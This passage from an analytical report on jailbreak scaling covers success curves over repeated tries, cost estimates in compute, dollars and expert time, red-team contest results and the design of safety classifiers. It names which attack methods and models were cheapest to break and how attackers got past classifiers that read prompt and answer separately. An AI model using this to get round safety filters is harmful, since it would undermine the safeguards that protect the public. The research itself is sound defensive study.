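Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that the power law does not require a beta distribution. Under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent a if and only if the density of θ near zero behaves like θ^(a−1), so only the hardest requests affect the exponent. This explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, where failures fell faster than any power law. All 159 requests succeeded against it within the permitted number of tries, so the set contained no group of very hard requests to slow the average's fall.

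Feng and colleagues measured exponents for twelve combinations of three automated attacks, two models and two judges, using the same 159 requests and 10,000 tries per request. The exponents ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. With an exponent of 0.15, making ten times as many tries leaves 71% of the failures, while with 1.44 it leaves under 4%. The same attack produced both extremes, the low one against GPT-4.1-mini and the high one against Llama-3.1-8B. An exponent therefore describes an attack, a model, a judge and a set of requests together, so it can't be used to rate the model alone.

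A single-try success rate can also put two attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that did worse than another on the first try had overtaken it by the fifteenth. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that a small exponent means risk grows rapidly, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

The beta distribution passed statistical tests of fit in nine of the twelve combinations. In the other three, an unusually large share of requests succeeded almost always or almost never, which a single smooth curve cannot easily describe.

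### The dispute over the tail

A power law needs some requests with a chance of success arbitrarily close to zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack removes them. If even the most resistant request has some minimum chance of success, the average failure rate becomes

C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN),

where μ depends on that minimum and ν on how many requests lie close to it. If the minimum is zero, μ is zero too, and the formula is an ordinary power law.

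Raising the minimum θ from 0 to 0.05 greatly lowers the average failure rate after many tries. If θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after 100 tries is 1/101, or about 1%. If θ is spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, it is 0.95^100/101, or about 0.006%. The two rates are similar for the first few tries, but then the exponential factor makes the second fall much faster.

Halder and colleagues tested Llama and OLMo models with and without text that an attacker had optimised to weaken refusals. As attempts increased, failures fell roughly as a power law without the text and exponentially with it. When the text was added, Llama-3.2-3B departed clearly from a power law, but a stronger model that they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to one.

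They explain the difference with a simplified model from the physics of disordered magnets. In the model, possible answers form clusters, some of them unsafe, and an attack makes the unsafe clusters more probable. Some requests still have almost no chance of an unsafe answer under a weak attack, but every request has an appreciable chance under a strong one. The calculation shows that this shift can happen, but only for strings of two symbols rather than language.

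Marco Biroli argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponential part may come from the test set instead. The average failure rate over a finite set of requests is a sum of finitely many exponential curves. Once every request but the hardest has succeeded, this average falls exponentially, however the chances of success are distributed across requests in general. For example, in a set of 400 requests whose hardest one succeeds once in 1,000 tries, the exponential fall has to begin after a few thousand tries.

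Biroli also rejects the plain power law. His model treats each try as an attempt to cross a barrier, much as molecules must cross an energy barrier to react. The chance of success per try, averaged over random variations of the request, is e^(−E), where E is the effective height of the request's barrier. The barrier heights approximately follow a bell curve, which contains fewer extremely hard requests than a power law needs. As a result, the exponent isn't fixed but grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tries, N.

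To test this, he used up to 400 requests from AdvBench, another standard set, on five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The main measurements used 100 random variations of each request and 300 answers to each variation, and a separate run used 10,000 variations with one answer each. He set the strength of the attack so that a typical try succeeded 1% to 5% of the time on each model, so the results can't be used to rank the models by safety. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries, and it never settled at a constant value. Doubling the number of tries removes 7% of the remaining failures when the exponent is 0.1 and 75% when it is 2.

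If the size of the test set causes the crossover, as Biroli proposes, then adding requests should delay it, which a true minimum chance of success would not predict. He drew random subsets of different sizes from his requests, and the larger subsets followed the slower curve for longer before turning exponential. His account could also explain the contrast that Halder and colleagues found, since a stronger attack makes even the hardest request in the set easier and so brings the crossover within the number of tries a test can reach.

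However, Biroli's tries were independent random variations, and he states that his model doesn't describe attacks that refine a prompt step by step, as Halder and colleagues' attacks did. Nobody has yet repeated those attacks on test sets of increasing size, so they may still have a true minimum. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* uses another form, a saturating exponential that rises and then levels off, but it plots success against the attacker's computing power.

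The choice of judge affects all of these curves. On the same set of answers, Biroli's main judge flagged 4.4% as unsafe and a stricter one flagged 0.3%. A person who checked flagged answers blind found that only 14% of those flagged by the main judge were really harmful, against 79% for the stricter judge. The exponent also kept growing under the stricter judge, but success took many more tries, and up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded in 10,000 tries.

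Feng and colleagues consider the possibility that some requests have no chance of success, in which case the attack success rate levels off below 100%. But 10,000 failures in a row rule out, at 95% confidence, only a chance of success per attempt above about 3 in 10,000. They fit a chance of zero, one in a million or 2^-128 almost equally well. Repeated sampling can therefore show that a request is easy to jailbreak, but not that it is as hard as cryptography requires.

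### Forecasting from small samples

Testing every request thousands of times is usually too expensive for a developer, so several methods estimate the rest of the curve from its beginning. The simplest is to try each request 100 times, use the observed share of successes as its θ, and compute 1 − (1 − θ)^N for a larger N. This underestimates the risk from requests that failed all 100 times, because the formula gives them a zero chance of success at any N. Many of those requests have a chance of perhaps one in 500 per attempt and will probably succeed within 1,000 tries.

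Feng and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution to the success counts of all the requests at once. The fit allows for the chance that a request with no successes was merely unlucky. Their preferred forecast then needs only the failure rate F that the developer measured after n tries and the fitted exponent:

predicted failure rate after N tries = F · (n/N)^a.

If 30% of requests remain after 100 tries and a is 0.3, the forecast is that 15% will remain after 1,000 tries. Across the twelve combinations, the beta fit's forecasts from 100 tries to 1,000 missed the true success rate by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for the obvious approach. In one case the true rate was 92.6%, and the beta fit predicted 89.4% while the obvious approach predicted 77.2%. Using only 80 of the 159 requests raised the typical error from about 1.7 points to 2.1, so a fairly small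 test set was enough for these forecasts.

The same formula can be turned around to estimate a work factor in tries. The number needed to leave only a share s of requests unanswered is

N = n · (F/s)^(1/a).

If F = 20% after 100 tries and a = 0.5, reducing F to 5% takes 1,600 tries and reducing it to 1% takes 40,000, so the last few requests account for most of the tries. Feng and colleagues tested the method in three cases by forecasting how many tries it would take to succeed on 95% of requests. The forecasts were 466, 382 and 197. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223, or roughly 8 or 9 bits of security.

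How far ahead such forecasts hold depends on the dispute over the tail. If the exponent keeps growing, a forecast that assumes a fixed one will predict too little success, and most of the remaining errors Feng and colleagues found were underestimates of this kind. Biroli compared the methods by fitting them to at most 100 variations of each request and forecasting up to 10,000. The beta method's forecast of the failure rate was typically off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on another, while his own method's was off by a factor of 1.2 on both. A simple power law did worse, with errors between a factor of 1.4 and a factor of 20 depending on the model and the judge.

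Schaeffer and colleagues had already found that it helps to estimate the distribution of θ before estimating the curve. On artificial data with a known exponent, their version of this method had about a tenth of the relative error of a straight-line fit to the success curve.

Jones and colleagues tried to forecast risk across different queries instead of repeated tries at the same request. They used a small sample of queries to predict the worst-query risk, which is the highest probability of harmful output among a much larger number of queries, n. Extreme value theory, the statistics of events such as record floods, implies that the largest values in many kinds of samples grow in a regular way as the sample grows. They convert each query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the highest score rises linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the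 sample and extend it to larger n.

This means that −log p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has p = 10^-8 and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10^-4. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10^-2 for 10,000 queries and 10^-1 for 100,000. A developer who stopped at 1,000 queries would have seen no query with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, although the worst of 100,000 is forecast to work one time in ten.

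Researchers tested the method on 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, measuring the probability of harmful output from several Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

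A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast with that margin may be good enough to warn a developer that a failure absent from testing will probably appear after release. The forecast is less useful against a determined attacker, because Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt. The forecasts for repeated tries also assume a fixed attack. If an attacker finds a better method after 200 failures, the success rate follows a different curve, which is very hard to predict from the first 200 tries.

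### What low per-try rates add up to

Most of these measurements used small or older models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, publishes more recent figures on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker lists the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. The last two columns below show what the cumulative chance of success over repeated attempts would be if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed.

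| Model (November 2026) | Subject | Success per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Biological | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Chemical | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Biological | 3.3% | 29% | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Chemical | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Biological | 6.2% | 47% | 99.8% |

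On this assumption, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts at the most resistant entry and 11 at the least resistant. Cutting the rate from 5.7% to 1.4% is a real improvement for a provider that bans accounts after a few suspicious messages, but makes little difference for one that allows hundreds of attempts.

Attempts are not independent, however, as Gray Swan's public red-teaming contests show. For its contest from November 16 to 27, 2026, the company lists 5.7 million messages from 4,508 people, an average of about 1,260 each. About 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If each message independently had a 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. But only 1,179 people, about a quarter, had any success, and they averaged 133 each. Some of the others may have given up early, but luck alone could explain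 so many failures only if most of them had sent about ten messages or fewer.

The results are also uneven because the target models differ. In the same contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An earlier contest that the company held with the UK's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025 had a similar overall success rate of 3.4%, with 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models (Gray Swan, 2025). The similarity is weak evidence about progress, since the contests used different models and the earlier one tested harmful actions by AI agents.

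The gap between participants most likely exists because skilled people learn from their failures and reuse whatever works. An average success rate per attempt exaggerates what a beginner can do with 100 tries and greatly understates what an expert can do after the first success, when almost every later try may work.

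## What finding a jailbreak costs in compute, money and expert time

The number of attempts needed to find a jailbreak doesn't show how much work each attempt took. A script can send thousands of messages overnight, while an expert may spend an hour preparing one. Researchers have therefore also measured how hard jailbreaks are to find in arithmetic operations, dollars and hours of skilled work. A system can look hard to attack by one of these measures and easy by another.

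### Compute

Ehghaghi and colleagues compare attacks by how much computation they require. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations, so a 250-token answer from a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 4 trillion operations, or 4 TFLOPs. In their tests, an attacker could make up to ten queries for each harmful request. Their risk-compute curve plots the share of requests that have succeeded against the average computation spent per request so far. The compute to 50% risk is the average computation per request at which half of the requests have succeeded, and they count it as infinite if an attack doesn't reach 50% within ten queries.

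The study tested three kinds of attack on 200 requests from HarmBench. The simplest uses ready-made templates, and another has a second language model rewrite the prompt after each failure. Gradient search, the most laborious, uses the target model's weights to compute how changes to the prompt would affect the answer. The table gives the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in TFLOPs per request.

| Model | Templates | Rewriting by a second model | Gradient search |
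|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before alignment training | 9 | 11 | 59 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after fine-tuning on example conversations | 52 | not reached | not reached |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 41 | 80 | 521 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 26 | 72 | 504 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13 | 34 | 174 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23 | 39 | 400 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21 | 31 | not reached |
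| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 25 | 45 | 189 |
| Qwen3 8B, with prompts found on Qwen2.5 0.5B | not tested | not tested | not reached |

Gradient search took about 20 times as much computation as templates did against the final version of Tulu 3. A developer who tested only gradient search would badly overestimate the computation needed for an attack, since attackers can use whichever method needs the least.

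More training did not always increase the compute that attacks needed. Fine-tuning Tulu 3 on example conversations raised the compute needed for the template attack from 9 to 52 TFLOPs, but later training, which had other aims besides safety, lowered it to 26. Within ten queries, templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the fine-tuning and on 90% after the reinforcement learning. Extra safety training on Qwen3 4B somewhat increased the compute needed for templates and rewriting, but the success rate of gradient search rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training had covered only attacks in ordinary language.

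The compute needed also varied by subject. For the Qwen3 model with extra safety training, template attacks needed about five times more compute to reach 50% risk for harassment than for cybercrime. For cybercrime and other illegal activities, an attacker got more harmful answers per unit of compute from this model than from the same model without the extra training.

Larger models take more compute to jailbreak partly because they take more compute to run. Gradient search took 20 times as much compute on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest. By Ehghaghi and colleagues' formulas, each step takes about five times as much compute on the larger model, so the search needed only about four times as many steps. An attacker may be able to avoid even those extra steps, because prompts found on a small open model sometimes work on a larger one. In the test of this shortcut, prompts from the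 0.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 15% of requests against an 8-billion-parameter model, and more compute hardly raised that rate.

The totals seem to be about four times too low, because one query to an 8-billion-parameter model plus one call to the judge should take about 36 TFLOPs by the stated formula. The discrepancy looks similar for all three attacks, so the comparisons between them should still hold. With or without this correction, the highest finite entry is between 2^48 and 2^51 operations. At the 2018 prices Rosulek gives, 2^50 processor cycles cost about $3.50. The gradient searches took at most ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or three minutes per request.

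These were small open models without a provider's filters, and none of the attacks adapted to a particular defence. The measurements also cover the effort needed for one request at a time. An attacker with a universal jailbreak searches once and reuses the result, so the effort needed to find one matters more than the effort per request.

### Money

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the dollar cost of finding a jailbreak for the flagship models of four companies. The team started with 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The team tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five domains. Those that worked on at least half went on to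 a test with 24 requests and then to one with 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average cost per jailbreak, calculated as total spending divided by the number found, was $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Neither the random search nor the red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

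Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. Of the red-teamer's 500 candidates, 385 (77%) worked on Grok, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, and 231 (46%) worked on Gemini, compared with 1.8%. But a jailbreak on Grok costs an average of $58 in charges, so expertise can save an attacker no more than that, which is less than many experts would charge for an hour's work.

An average is not quite what an attacker needs to know, because one jailbreak is enough. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the expected cost of finding the first one in a given domain:

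cost ≈ (price per query) × (queries per candidate) × (candidates tried before one works) × (correction for near-duplicates).

The hypothetical attacker tests each candidate jailbreak on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. The attacker then tests the remaining candidates on 103 requests, enough to distinguish, with conventional statistical confidence, an 85% success rate from a 75% one. The last factor raises the estimate when the successful candidates are mostly variations on one idea, because the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

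| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

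The prices depend heavily on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, lists a cost of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, apparently the plain average, while the estimate for a first jailbreak there is $206. An attacker who skips the eight-request screen and runs the full test on every candidate would pay $954. The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, although the random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology.

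### What a failed search rules out

The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound on the cost when the search found no universal jailbreak. If 1,000 random draws produce no success, then at 95% confidence fewer than about 0.3% of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. An attacker drawing from the same pool would therefore need more than about 330 candidates on average. The bound works out to about $43 per candidate, or 41 cents for each of the candidate's 103 queries.

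The $14,200 bound looks too high for an attacker who screens candidates first. A candidate that fails the screen uses only eight queries instead of 103. If nearly all candidates fail, the formula gives about a thirteenth of the cost, roughly $1,100. Yet Timm and colleagues report $14,200 both with and without screening. They also report it for all 12 combinations of model and domain where they found nothing, though the price of a query surely differs between models. With the lower figure, Claude and GPT would still be the most expensive to attack, but the proven gap would be closer to tenfold or twentyfold than to the more than hundredfold that FAR.AI reports.

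The bound applies only to random draws from this pool. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust a prompt in response to the target's answers. They describe these attacks as particularly effective against the most robust models but much more expensive to run. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

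Other testers have jailbroken models that this search could not. FAR.AI's 1,500 candidates also included no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. But the UK AI Security Institute developed one for the model's cyber safeguards in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, and the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, so the two teams may have faced different defences. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of OpenAI's documentation by the security company Penligent, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its release, some within hours. OpenAI says it has mitigated those specific attacks. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that a cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led the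 US government to restrict the model until June 30, 2026.

Besides omitting some methods, the dollar figures cover only the charges for queries and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Building the software, writing test requests and replacing banned accounts would add to the cost. On the other hand, the automated judges missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks in a sample that people checked, so the random search may have found more jailbreaks than were counted.

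An attacker who doesn't care which model helps will choose the one that takes the least time and money to jailbreak, as long as it is capable enough. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to search for a new jailbreak. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also by FAR.AI, reports that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a capable model with downloadable weights. A jailbreak published for its predecessor worked unchanged.

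The effort needed to find a jailbreak can also change within months. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026), a security company's research group, gave Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 93 for resistance to attack and Grok 4.3 a score of 16, although the flagship models it compared were fairly close in average performance. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, also with a score of 93. A new version could just as easily be less resistant, so the effort measured on one release is a poor guide to the next.

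### Expert time

Skilled work is probably the largest input that the dollar figures leave out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. They needed 10 minutes for the older system, because a publicly known weakness was enough, and more than seven hours for the newer one, which required a new technique. By late 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

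The increase is about 40-fold, or a little over five bits of security in cryptographic terms. This is a real improvement, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer than its experts. But at an assumed wage of $200 an hour, seven hours of work costs only $1,400.

A single measurement is also weak evidence about the average. If the experts had the same chance of success in every hour, the time to a first success would follow an exponential distribution. One observation of seven hours would then be compatible, at 90% confidence, with an average from about 2.3 to 136 hours. Another team, or the same team on another day, might have needed much more or less time.

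Xander Davies, who works on safeguards at the institute, calls hours a "pretty rough metric". In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), he said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He also said that times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. A single number for a model's resistance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which requests it covers.

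Experts' skills and tools also change, so an hour of expert work is a less stable unit than an arithmetic operation. Davies says that whenever defenders made progress over two years, his team also developed more sophisticated attacks. Seven hours of work by a better-equipped team in 2025 may therefore indicate a stronger defence than seven hours in 2024. A defence that took seven hours to break the first time could also take minutes once the team has a suitable tool.

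More recent results don't show a clear trend. Finding a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took six hours in 2026, close to the seven hours for the system tested in 2025, but the 2026 test concerned cyber misuse rather than biology, which the institute generally found to be the best-defended subject. The newer result suggests that a company can make cyber jailbreaks take hours too, but it doesn't show whether resistance to biological misuse has improved since 2025.

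Progress in making models harder to jailbreak seems to depend more on what companies spend on safeguards than on how capable their models are. The UK AI Security Institute used attacks from its 2025 contest with Gray Swan to compare models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The contest tested AI agents on many kinds of misuse, so the relation could be different for biology alone. Still, the result gives developers little reason to expect that smarter models will become hard to jailbreak without further effort.

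Contests also make skilled labour look cheaper than it is. Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes since September 2024 for 8.5 million conversations with models, or about 12 cents per conversation if the total is not much above $1 million. Most participants must be working for enjoyment, practice or reputation, or in the hope of a prize. Criminals may be able to use similar free labour if enthusiasts publish their results.

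### What the attacker gets

A jailbreak is less useful if it makes the model worse at its task. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax, and earlier studies found it could be large. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured it at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks and five sets of multiple-choice science questions. They tried ten ways of asking each jailbroken model the questions and used the best score, as a careful attacker would.

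Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model in the study, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. More complicated jailbreaks usually caused larger losses, as did questions that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA but 12.0% on WMDP-Bio, a set of biology questions that depends more on recall and that O'Brien and colleagues also used.

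Even a small loss of accuracy can matter in a long task. If a model normally gets each step right 80% of the time, its chance of completing a project that needs ten correct steps in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If a jailbreak lowers the accuracy of each step by 7.7%, that chance falls to about 5%, and with a loss of 33.1% it falls to 0.2%. In a preliminary test on a task for AI agents, Zhu and colleagues found a larger average loss of 40%, using a subset of the jailbreaks and a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals.

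Defenders can't count on such losses, because attackers can choose the jailbreaks that reduce a model's performance least. The strongest automated attack in the study got past Anthropic's protective filters in most cases and lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2%. Of the jailbreaks it generated, those that did best against the filters reduced performance no more than the others. Penligent also reports that the jailbreaks the UK institute found for GPT-5.6 supported long cyber tasks and seemed to preserve the model's performance. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for leading models not rely on jailbreaks making the models much less capable.

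Multiple-choice scores are still an imperfect measure of value. They don't measure whether an untrained person could use the answers, or how much the answers add to what a search engine would provide. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. A jailbreak that costs $58 may be worth nothing if its detailed instructions are wrong. A criminal who can use a $14,000 jailbreak against hundreds of companies could find it a bargain.

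The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, the range of tasks the jailbreak works on and how easy it is to use, as Ferreira reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026). The proposed system is based on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software flaws. Under this system, a jailbreak that took months to find could be rated severe if anyone who obtains it can use it easily.

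### When software does the searching

Automation replaces some of the expert's hours with computation. In tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote failed prompts without human help. A run of up to ten queries on each of 200 requests took 30 to 60 minutes on one graphics processor, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. The attack succeeded on 97% of requests against the largest Qwen2.5 model.

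The savings are largest when an attacker can reuse the software. If building a search tool costs F dollars, each use costs c in computing charges, and its owner uses it m times, the average cost per search is

F/m + c.

As an invented example, if building a search tool costs F = $50,000 and each search costs c = $300, the first jailbreak costs $50,300, but the average over 100 searches is $800. The expert's labour is mostly in F, so sharing the tool spreads that labour over more attackers, and anyone who receives a finished copy pays only c. The FAR.AI estimates include c but leave out F.

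AI models can also do some of the preparation that once needed specialists. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft harmful requests and grading guides. They chose open models to rate the requests because commercial ones often refused. A poorly protected model can thus reduce the labour needed to attack a better-protected one, even if it can't supply the knowledge the attacker wants.

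People are still useful where software cannot check whether the model's answer would work. FAR.AI paid two specialist companies to review the more technical half of its test requests, and even those experts disagreed about some of the chemistry and explosives requests. An attacker who can't judge a biological protocol may get a convincing one from an automated search without knowing whether it would work. In computer intrusion, a program can often run the model's code to test whether it works, so automation probably removes more of the labour.

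As computation makes up more of the cost, attacks should also get cheaper whenever computation does. If the price of model use halved every year, a search that costs $14,200 today would cost $3,550 in two years, even with no improvement in the method. Falling prices also make ciphers cheaper to break, but a designer can offset each halving by adding one bit to the key.

Account closures can add to the cost of an automated search. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts in its tests, and a criminal searching on that scale has to use accounts that the provider can monitor and close. If the provider closes each account after 50 suspicious prompts, a search of 100,000 such prompts needs 2,000 accounts. At $5 each, the accounts alone would cost $10,000, far more than the query charges FAR.AI estimates for the two weaker models it tested.

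## Whether defenders can raise attack costs faster than their own

When computation gets cheaper, the designer of a cipher can lengthen the key. AES-256 takes about 40% more work per block than AES-128, because it runs 14 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, but it has 2^128 times as many keys. To keep jailbreaks out of reach for long, a developer would need a safeguard with a similar setting, one that multiplies the attacker's work while adding only a little to the developer's. Classifiers, adversarial training, longer reasoning and query limits all have settings that make attacks harder, but nobody has shown that any of them increases the attacker's work so much faster than the developer's.

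### Better classifiers for less computation

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its classifiers against people trying to beat them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the prompt, and another scores the answer after every token and stops it once the score passes a threshold. Both are language models that Anthropic fine-tuned on examples another model wrote from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow (such as explaining high-school chemistry) and what to block (such as purifying restricted chemicals). To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples.

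Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single technique that made the prototype answer ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), they submitted 113 reports. No report got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, though nine got answers to more than six. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it useless as a product.

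An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, had smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics. Its refusal rate on ordinary conversations was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, and it used 23.7% more computation. On an automated test with unfamiliar jailbreaks, it reduced the success rate from 86% to under 5%, which is at least a 17-fold reduction, or about four bits. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks, and people who could adapt to the new version might have succeeded more often.

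Neither of the two classifiers looked at the prompt and the answer together, and attackers learned to exploit this. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer in the context of the prompt but takes about 50% more computation than the older pair.

Most of the later reductions in compute came from running the large classifier on only some of the traffic. If running it on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the two-stage version takes about 0.43, because a classifier a third of the size reads everything (0.33) and passes on about 10% (0.10). The production version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers the model has already produced while writing its answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for one open model, such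 a probe takes 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier, so it adds almost no compute. The probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the total to 0.055, about an eighth of the two-stage figure. For that traffic, the system averages the probe's score with the large classifier's. Ball and colleagues' theorem about weak filters doesn't cover filters that read a model's internals, including this one.

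The table counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are jailbreaks that got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions. The intervals are calculated from the published counts.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Rate per million queries (95% interval) | Computation (older pair = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 (10 to 32) | 100 | 0.073% |
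| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 21) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production version needs about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. If the older pair added about 24% to the computation needed for an answer, the production version adds less than 1%. Attackers also appear to have needed nearly four times as many queries per vulnerability as with the older pair, a gain of about two bits of security, whereas cipher designers can't increase security and reduce computation at the same time.

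The savings in computation are well established, but the gain in security is much less certain. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and finding two gives a 95% interval of 0.24 to 7.2 for the expected number. Under the same assumption, the 95% interval for the exchange classifier's vulnerability rate runs from 20 times lower than the older pair's to twice as high. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about one time in four.

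Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were only as robust as the older pair, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. So the newer designs are probably better as a group, but the data aren't enough to rank them individually. The real uncertainty is larger than in this calculation, because one skilled person may find several related vulnerabilities. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the reward scheme and half of the questions before testing the last two.

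Universal jailbreaks are rarer still. Four of the vulnerabilities in the older pair drew answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail, as did one in the exchange classifier. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The production version has so far been tested only in the programme, where participants spent about 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, but if the production version were as vulnerable to universal jailbreaks as the older pair, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of finding none in 198,000 queries.

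### Looking for a dial

These gains came from a few good ideas, and a developer can't come up with more of them at will the way a cipher designer can add bits to a key. A security parameter has to be something the defender can keep increasing, and classifiers have at least three candidates.

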